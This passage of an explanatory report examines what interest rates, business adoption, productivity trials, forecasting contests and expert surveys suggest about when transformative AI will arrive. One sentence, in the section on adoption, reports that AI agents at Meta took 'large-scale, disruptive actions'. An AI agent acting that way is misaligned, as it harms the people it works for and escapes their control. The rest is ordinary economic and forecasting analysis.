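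Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, to separate releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the p-value for each group, which is roughly the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. The p-values allow for the number of bonds tested.

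| Releases | Random dates, 15 trading days either side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted data, 15 days | Shifted data, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence of an effect on yields is suggestive for all releases together and stronger for good news alone. There is no sign that bad news had an effect. Larger revisions towards an earlier date also went with larger falls in yields. For ten-year inflation-linked bonds, the correlation was 0.61 over the shorter period but weak and not significant over the longer one.

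The pattern held up in several checks. The original version, Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, but yields also fell around good-news releases in 2025. Allowing for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news made little difference at long maturities. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which could have distorted the results, but the fall in yields remained when Andrews and Farboodi left out any single date. Leaving out certain sets of two or three dates made the fall statistically insignificant, as one might expect with only 17 good-news releases.

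They also report a puzzling result by Daniel Björkegren, who found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open-weight ones, which anyone can download. If investors care only about how fast AI is advancing, whether a model is open or closed should not obviously matter.

### What the falls would mean

The formula predicts that yields will rise if investors conclude that AI will bring faster growth or that it might kill everyone. Instead, yields fell most clearly when forecasters moved their predicted dates for general AI earlier.

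One response is to keep the standard model and infer what investors expected. With risk aversion of 2, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or a society so rich that money no longer matters. Both have the same effect in the model because a bond would be useless to its owner in either case.

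Over 30 releases, the falls add up to 1.47 percentage points of growth or 2.93 percentage points of annual risk. The fall in growth would wipe out most of an ordinary 2% rate. For risk to fall that much, investors would have to have put it at nearly 3% a year at the start, unless they raised their estimate between releases. Andrews and Farboodi consider some of the model's assumptions implausible and don't insist on either figure.

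Greater uncertainty could also explain lower yields. But doubt about long-run growth compounds over time, so it should lower expected interest rates more for the distant future than for the near future. Andrews and Farboodi instead found that rates fell by similar amounts for all periods between 10 and 20 years ahead. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, an analysis by the large bond manager PIMCO, nevertheless suggests that people may be saving more as a precaution. That could still be right if they are worried about their own jobs rather than the growth of the whole economy.

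A change in the probability of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation either. Such an outcome would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same day both useless, so a change in its probability should affect their prices equally. But long-dated ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower long-run inflation.

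### Unequal gains, a savings glut or safer debt

The standard model treats the economy as if one typical person owned everything. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) summarises a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI benefits some people much more than others. In this model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the real rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero. The gains go to people who own shares and other risky assets. The people who determine the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less because AI makes their work less valuable, so they save more.

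Chow and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They argued that wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices, so if an elite expected to become extremely rich, their reluctance to save would still push rates up. Chow and colleagues are right if the people who set the price of safe bonds will mostly share in the gains from AI, and Maresca is right if they mostly won't.

Maresca's model also predicts that the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds will grow from 6% to more than 20%. But inequality does not always lower rates. In an earlier model, Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

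The economist Ricardo Caballero proposes a savings glut as an explanation for falling interest rates. Wealthy households save a larger share of what they have, so if an AI boom makes them richer, total saving rises and rates fall, even if everyone's consumption grows. If he is right, good news about AI should increase investors' wealth first. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent rise in Nvidia's shares or the wider stock market around AI releases, which counts somewhat against his explanation, although much of the gain may have gone to the owners of private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

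Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth would improve the US government's finances, so investors would accept a lower yield on its bonds. If so, good news about AI should make it cheaper to insure against a US default, and Treasury yields should fall further than company bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insurance. Company bond yields also fell, and their gap with Treasury yields did not widen. This is the best-tested of the three explanations, and the evidence does not support it well, though the comparison with company bonds is imperfect because AI also changes how risky companies are.

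None of these theories explains why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointments were mild. On another Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will arrive before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 "bad" releases, compared with 1.3 points around the good ones. Most of this evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because forecasters already put this probability above 95% by autumn 2023.

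### Which timelines interest rates can rule out

Even if the standard model is right, a moderate chance of transformative AI has little effect on long-term rates. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will be 10% a year for the next thirty years, and an 80% chance that it will be 2%. With impatience of 1% and risk aversion of 2, the 30-year real rate should be about 5.7%, compared with 5% if 2% growth were certain. A bond's payment would hardly matter to investors if fast growth had made them rich, so the bond's value today depends almost entirely on the case where growth is 2%.

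The probability of an extreme outcome limits how much it can raise bond yields. If an event with probability p would make a bond useless before it matures in h years, that risk adds about −ln(1 − p) ÷ h to the annual yield. At the same probability, rapid growth that leaves money with some value adds less.

| Chance before the bond matures | Most it adds to a 10-year yield | Most it adds to a 30-year yield |
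|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

At the end of 2022, the 10-year and 30-year real interest rates in the United States were both 1.6%. If investors had seen a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, the 10-year rate without that risk would have been about −5%, which is very hard to believe. If they had seen a 50% chance within thirty years, the 30-year rate without that risk would have been about −0.7%. That is low, but the actual 30-year rate had been negative earlier that year. The original argument is therefore much stronger against ten-year timelines than against thirty-year ones.

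Halperin thinks interest rates rule out investors confidently expecting growth of 10% or 30% a year soon, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to distinguish from everything else that affects rates. Rates also provide almost no evidence about whether transformative AI will come in 2070 or 2100, because very few bonds last longer than thirty years.

Interest rates can't show when investors expect AGI, because rates depend on expected consumption and survival rather than on what AI can do. An investor who expects AGI by 2030 but its economic effects much later would have no reason to demand unusual yields. And if Maresca's 2026 model is right, even an investor who expects explosive growth within ten years might willingly buy a bond that pays almost nothing.

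## How fast businesses adopt AI and gain from it

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that businesses will be slow to gain from AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They still expect AI to be important, since they also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

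In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in their newsletter of the same name. They write that their argument doesn't depend on technical progress slowing down, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in it.

### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to economic gain into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The last two stages make up diffusion. The examples in the table come from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

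| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that make AI more capable | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Innovation | Companies turn those methods into products | An AI code editor | The gap between an impressive model and a useful product |
| Early adoption | People start using the products and learn what they are good for | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits and learning |
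| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and customs change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation | The need for many people to change together |

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that, on this account, progress depends on feedback between research and everyday use. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, a company develops superintelligence more or less alone in its laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people mistake deployment for diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. Most American doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

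In the ChatGPT example, however, slow human habits were only part of the barrier. Use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use them, so a badly designed menu had also been limiting their use.

Other barriers will be harder to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that earlier software has already sped up most of the work that computers do well, so the steps AI can take over are rarely the ones that hold a process up. Suppose a building permit takes 100 days, of which 10 are spent on paperwork and 90 on inspections, consultation and waiting for a committee. An AI that did the paperwork instantly would reduce the total to 90 days, and a more intelligent AI doing the same paperwork would save no more time. Competition may also absorb the gains in law and some other fields, since neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both can produce twice as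 many documents.

The main question is whether AI will remain a tool that organisations have to reorganise around. If an AI agent could do an entire remote job, a firm might be able to hire it like a person, with an email account and a manager, and would then need to reorganise far less. Narayanan and Kapoor think the barriers to adoption lie mostly outside AI systems, so better systems will not overcome them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, and that a slow start does not show that AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

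So far, replacing staff with agents has proved difficult even for a company that builds AI. Meta abandoned a plan to go "AI-native" that included cutting some teams by 60%, and agents took "large-scale, disruptive actions", according to an Ars Technica report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

Crime may be an exception to slow diffusion. Replying to the journalist Derek Thompson in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adapt.

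### Electric factories and the productivity J-curve

The standard historical comparison is with electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The first factories to electrify often just replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which saved some fuel. The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around the shaft. That usually required a new building and new ways of managing the factory. Electric motors were on sale in the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David, who made the comparison famous in 1990, dates the surge in American factory productivity to the 1920s.

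Steam power was no faster to bring gains. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine (cited in IMF, 2025). At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity. Steam also required workers to move into factories, just as computers later required firms to reorganise their administration.

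A firm that adopts a major technology first has to spend time redesigning its work, training its staff and sorting out its data. Its output falls or stagnates during this period and rises later. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern a productivity J-curve, because a graph of productivity looks a little like the letter J.

In an invented example, a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of output a year. It moves some of them off their usual work to reorganise the firm around AI, and this gradually makes the others more productive. The example leaves out the price of the AI itself.

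| Year | Workers reorganising the firm | Output per remaining worker | Total output | Running gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100,000 | $10.00 million | None |
| 1 | 10 | $100,000 | $9.00 million | −$1.00 million |
| 2 | 10 | $105,000 | $9.45 million | −$1.55 million |
| 3 | 5 | $112,000 | $10.64 million | −$0.91 million |
| 4 | 0 | $120,000 | $12.00 million | +$1.09 million |
| 5 | 0 | $120,000 | $12.00 million | +$3.09 million |

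The firm ends up 20% more productive but does not recover its costs until year four. Official statistics exaggerate the early loss because national accounts mostly don't count reorganisation as investment. The statistics would show productivity falling by 10% in year one, even though ten people spent that year building something valuable.

The delay is longer for a whole economy, since firms don't all start at once. If a tenth of firms went through this process each year, total output would be 1% below its starting level in year one and 1.55% below it in year two. In year four it would be only about 1% above that level, even though the earliest adopters would already have gained 20%.

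The J-curve is a little too convenient as an explanation for weak early results, because in the first year a firm wasting money on AI looks the same as one investing wisely. The theory can be tested only once the earliest adopters should be past the initial dip in productivity. If they still show no gains after several years, the simpler explanation is that AI hasn't helped them much.

### How many businesses and workers use AI

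About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it every day.

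The Census Bureau's figure is lower than Gallup's partly because it counts businesses, most of which are small. If 75 businesses with ten workers each don't use AI, and 25 businesses with a hundred workers each do, then a quarter of the businesses use AI, but 77% of the workers have an employer that does. Employees may also use a chatbot without their employer knowing.

Gallup's two figures differ because the first includes people who use AI very little. Someone who asked a chatbot to rewrite two emails a few months apart would probably count among the 53%. The share of working hours that involve AI is a better measure. Narayanan's World Bank slides cite an early estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown since, but there is probably still a similar gap between how many people have used AI and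 how much they rely on it.

Higher profits are a later stage of economic gain. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. A company with a tiny gain counts as much as one that has doubled its profits, so gains could have grown at the companies that already had some without changing the share. But the share should have risen if many firms had been coming out of the dip in their J-curves.

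Call centres are a good place to look for effects on employment, because chatbots can do much of the work and companies can easily measure the savings. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half the workers who left call centre jobs found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Contact centres and related firms in the Philippines, meanwhile, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association.

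A fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is slow by the standards of AI research. But it followed more than a decade of growth, so the number of jobs is probably further below the old trend than below the peak.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

None of these figures measures how much more work a person gets done with AI. The best way to find out is to assign AI use at random. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

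METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had believed that AI made them faster, and on average they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

The developers in this trial used early 2025 tools on code they knew very well, so the result is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. METR began a larger study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

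METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and one that takes twenty hours by hand but two with AI. AI reduces the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the time AI saves are probably too low.

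The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven some people away. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, found it hard to record how long a task took. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

The developers' refusal to give up AI shows that they like working with it, and probably that it has become more useful, since people rarely insist on keeping a useless tool. But it doesn't show how much more useful AI has become, because the original developers also thought AI was helping them while it slowed them down.

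### What people say they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on how METR phrased the question. On one of these measures, respondents put the multiple at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

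The difference between speed and value matters because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, the researcher finishes the usual work in 32 hours and spends the other eight building interactive charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the researcher can truthfully report working three times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much as four hours of the usual work, the week's output is worth 10% more than before.

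Even careful answers about value can be wrong, because respondents have to imagine a month without AI. METR examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

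The respondents were not typical, either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and people with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to reply. Individuals also cannot easily tell how their use of AI affects everyone else. For example, a programmer who produces twice as much code may double the work of the colleague who has to check it.

To avoid these problems, one question asked how much of a month's salary people would give up to keep AI for that month. The median answer was 29%. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied widely and employers, not workers, receive most of the benefit.

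### Soaring revenue and ordinary economic growth

AI companies' sales contrast sharply with these cautious numbers, and customers clearly find the products worth paying for. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its sales grew by 47% in that quarter, after more than doubling in the second.

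AI's effects are much less visible in the wider economy. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Thompson's observations that growth in gross domestic product (GDP) has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI. Young workers may be an exception. *The Wire* lists a Stanford study that reports a 19% fall in entry-level employment in fields affected by AI.

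AI revenue can soar while the economy grows at an ordinary rate, partly because the economy is so large. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of American GDP, and some of that comes from customers abroad. Two more years of 47% growth every quarter would take it to between 4% and 5% of GDP, but its revenue growth is already slowing.

AI companies' revenue can also grow without raising total output. GDP counts the value each business adds to what it buys. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and sells its clients the same advice at the same price, the AI company and its suppliers add $1 million of value and the law firm adds $1 million less, so GDP does not change. GDP rises only if the law firm produces more, or if people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

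Early in a J-curve, firms' spending on AI raises AI companies' revenue years before it raises productivity. The slow-diffusion theory therefore predicts a sales boom, which one would also expect at the start of a rapid transformation.

GDP provides a rough check on METR's survey. Suppose technical workers like those in the survey produce 5% of a country's output. If AI went from multiplying their output by 1.3 to multiplying it by 2 in a year, their output would grow by 54% and the country's by 2.7%. That alone would exceed normal annual growth in the United States. Since growth has been average, either the respondents exaggerated, or they are far from typical, or much of what they made has yet to be sold. All three are probably true to some extent.

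### A prediction about forecasting

Few of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims are precise enough to test within a year or two. One is the prediction in their original essay that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They meant particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools.

Metaculus, the forecasting website, runs a contest that comes close to testing this. A team of ten professional forecasters competes against the ten best AI systems. The questions are more varied than the prediction requires. The typical examples Metaculus gives are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date.

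The latest results came out on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the human team won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
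| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The summer gap was tiny compared with the variation in scores between questions (p = 0.935), so the contest was effectively a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. A year earlier, one of Metaculus's own bots had come 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Cup is a weaker test of the prediction, because its human entrants compete as individuals and many of them answer only some of the questions.

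The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, also points to a tie between AI and people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems may be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events. When researchers showed an older model, GPT-4.5, the market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, because a system that repeats the market's opinion can match good forecasters without being able to replace them.

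The prediction, as worded, has held so far, because the bots have equalled trained people but not meaningfully outperformed them. It looks much less likely to hold than it did in mid-2025, when the bots were 20 points behind. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) already describes AI as equalling or beating the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor made this prediction because they think a computer can't win at forecasting by calculating more, as it can at chess. They think trained teams with simple tools are already close to the limit that chance sets on any forecast. If so, bots should catch up with the professionals and then stop improving. If the professionals are far from that limit, bots should soon pull ahead. The 2026 results fit both possibilities, because either could produce a tie for a season or two.

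How accurate forecasts can get probably varies by subject. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that sports results depend heavily on luck, but that someone who understood both AI and economics well enough might know almost for certain whether AI will take most jobs by 2050.

Narayanan and Kapoor last published a defence of the prediction in their September 2025 guide, before the close results. The list of their main essays in *At a glance* runs to August 2026 and includes nothing about the contests. In the guide, they add that advances in AI also improve human forecasters, who can use the new tools. That is reasonable, but it could make the prediction impossible to refute, because a person who may consult the best bot should never do much worse than the bot. The original wording avoids this by allowing people only "simple" tools.

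A clear win for the bots would show that Narayanan and Kapoor had misjudged what AI can do, but it would be little evidence about diffusion, because their economic argument is about how long organisations take to put AI to use. Forecasting may now become a good test of that argument too. Alexander notes that a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and AI can now supply forecasts of similar quality far more conveniently. If capability and price were the main obstacles to using forecasts, governments and companies should start using many more of them.

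There is some reason to doubt that decision-makers will use AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have long underused forecasts, partly because a forecast rarely shows how a decision would change the outcome. A minister who learns that a recession is 20% likely still doesn't know whether a tax cut would make one less likely. The minister would need a conditional forecast, which Alexander lists first among the abilities AI forecasters have yet to prove.

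## Surveys and forecasting panels, and how accurate they have been

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016 about when they expect advanced AI. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel every month, and Metaculus collects predictions from anyone who wants to submit one. Their central estimates for something like AGI range from 2030 to 2050. Much of the disagreement comes from whom they ask and how they word the question.

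### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who have published at top AI conferences and in top journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The questions have stayed almost the same, so the results can be compared across years. The 2024 results came out in September 2026, under a title announcing that advanced AI would arrive "sooner than we thought", but the researchers had answered in December 2024, 21 months earlier.

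In the 2023 survey, for example, it took a lot of work to get from the answers to the published date. The question about high-level machine intelligence was answered by 1,714 researchers. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that half of them were asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half were asked for the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

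Researchers give different forecasts depending on whether a survey asks for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached or for the chance that it is reached by a given year. The answers should match, because both questions ask for points on the same probability curve. But a researcher who answers "20 years" to the first question might say 30% when asked for the chance within 20 years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences in wording shift forecasts by ten to fifteen years.

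AI Impacts then turns the answers into one forecast:

1. For each researcher, fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the three answers, giving a probability for every future year.
2. For each year, take the average of all the researchers' probabilities.
3. Report the year in which this average reaches 50%.

An averaged forecast can differ from what the typical researcher thinks. If three of five researchers give a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 and the other two give it 5%, the average is 38%. The combined forecast therefore reaches 50% after 2040, even though most of the five think the milestone will probably have arrived by then.

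Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and averaging them involve judgement. For instance, a gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so it can't represent someone who thinks the milestone may never come. And if a researcher gives chances of 5%, 10% and 20% for the three future years, the date when the chance reaches 50% comes entirely from the curve.

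With this method, the 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved only one year in that period and then thirteen years by the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part in the survey reported in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A reader commenting on the paper objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring. But they could only compare observable characteristics, not the opinions of people who didn't reply.

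A much less representative survey shows how much the choice of respondents can change the forecast date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters who were mostly early in their AI careers. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Half expected high-level machine intelligence, as Grace and colleagues defined it, by 2030, which is 17 years earlier than the date from the 2023 survey.

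### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

In 2023, AI Impacts asked a separate group of researchers about the full automation of labour, meaning every occupation rather than every task. Their combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

The researchers put full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, an order that makes no sense. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence.

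Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and groups of this size should have had similar opinions about AI, so the difference must come mostly from the questions. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of ones they can picture a computer doing, while "every occupation" makes them think of plumbers and surgeons. Some may also have been thinking about adoption, despite the instruction to ignore it.

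The gap between forecasts for full automation and for high-level machine intelligence already appeared in the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years, while the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years. AI Impacts acknowledged in *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) that its headline date was biased because it left out the answers about full automation. People who quote 2047 as the view of AI researchers also leave out the full automation answers, usually without knowing it.

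If a change of wording can shift the answer by decades, most respondents are probably making up a forecast on the spot, influenced by the question, rather than reporting one they had already worked out. Any single date they give therefore deserves little trust.

Changes over time look more reliable. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. As a share of the time remaining, these changes are nearly identical. The wait fell from 38 years to 24 for high-level machine intelligence, or 37%, and from 142 years to 93 for full automation, or 35%. Researchers in both groups seem to have reacted to the same news in about the same way, although their initial forecasts were very different.

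### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years (*Introducing LEAP*). Each month, the institute sends new questions to the panel's more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, people from the industry, policy researchers and economists.

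*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the superforecasters qualified through their records in forecasting tournaments, and the rest through Good Judgment Open, a public website for geopolitical forecasts. Their skill has persisted over several years, but the evidence comes from questions about geopolitics. The experts took the early surveys seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each.

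The panel made its AGI forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile employee on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

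The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The date of 2050 is easy to misquote because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8, the chance that it does, removes that assumption. An expert who gave all the median answers would then see a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

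Because there is no agreed test for AGI, the institute asks whether more than half of the panel will agree that it exists. This gives the question a definite answer, but panellists have to predict one another's opinions as well as the technology. The institute misreported one of its early results because of a question of this type, and corrected the report after a blogger called titotal pointed out the mistake. For example, if every panellist were certain that 30% of the panel would describe progress as rapid, their average answer would be 30%, but they would all put the chance of a majority saying so at zero.

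A standing panel improves on separate surveys by questioning the same people more than once. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards score 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, so most people's view of AI's long-run importance changed little over nine months of rapid progress.

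### Metaculus

Metaculus lets people choose which questions to answer and change their forecasts at any time, so its forecasters are neither a sample nor a panel. The site has two well-known questions about AGI, and the answer to each depends on a list of tests.

To count as "weakly general" AI, a single system must do things that a typical college graduate could do. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* lists some of the requirements. The system must be able to explain how it works, solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question about "general" AI has harder tests, including some in robotics.

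In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for weakly general AI was September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For general AI, the median was November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. About 1,800 people had made predictions about weakly general AI, and about 1,900 had made predictions about general AI.

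Forecasters on the site also estimated how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and their median is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. This order looks strange, but medians don't strictly add up in this way, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence.

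Metaculus's forecast date for weak AGI was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 about two years later, and January 2026 by the time of The Decoder's report. No system had met the criteria by the end of that month, so the last of these forecasts was too early, although Metaculus forecasters are often accused of reacting too slowly to AI.

The forecast may have missed because nobody ran the required test, rather than because AI fell short of expectations. The question requires someone to test the system and announce the result, and a company with a model that can do professional work has little reason to prove that it can also finish an old video game. Precise criteria make a forecast possible to score, but they can end up measuring something that nobody cares about any more.

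| | AI Impacts | LEAP | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Researchers who have published at top AI venues | Selected experts, superforecasters and members of the public | Anyone |
| When | 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Every month since mid-2025 | At any time |
| Milestone | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI beats strong professionals at most non-physical work, at a reasonable price | One system passes a list of tests |
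| Median date | 2047 (2023 survey) | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 | 2027 for the weak version, 2030 for the strong one |

### How the forecasts have fared

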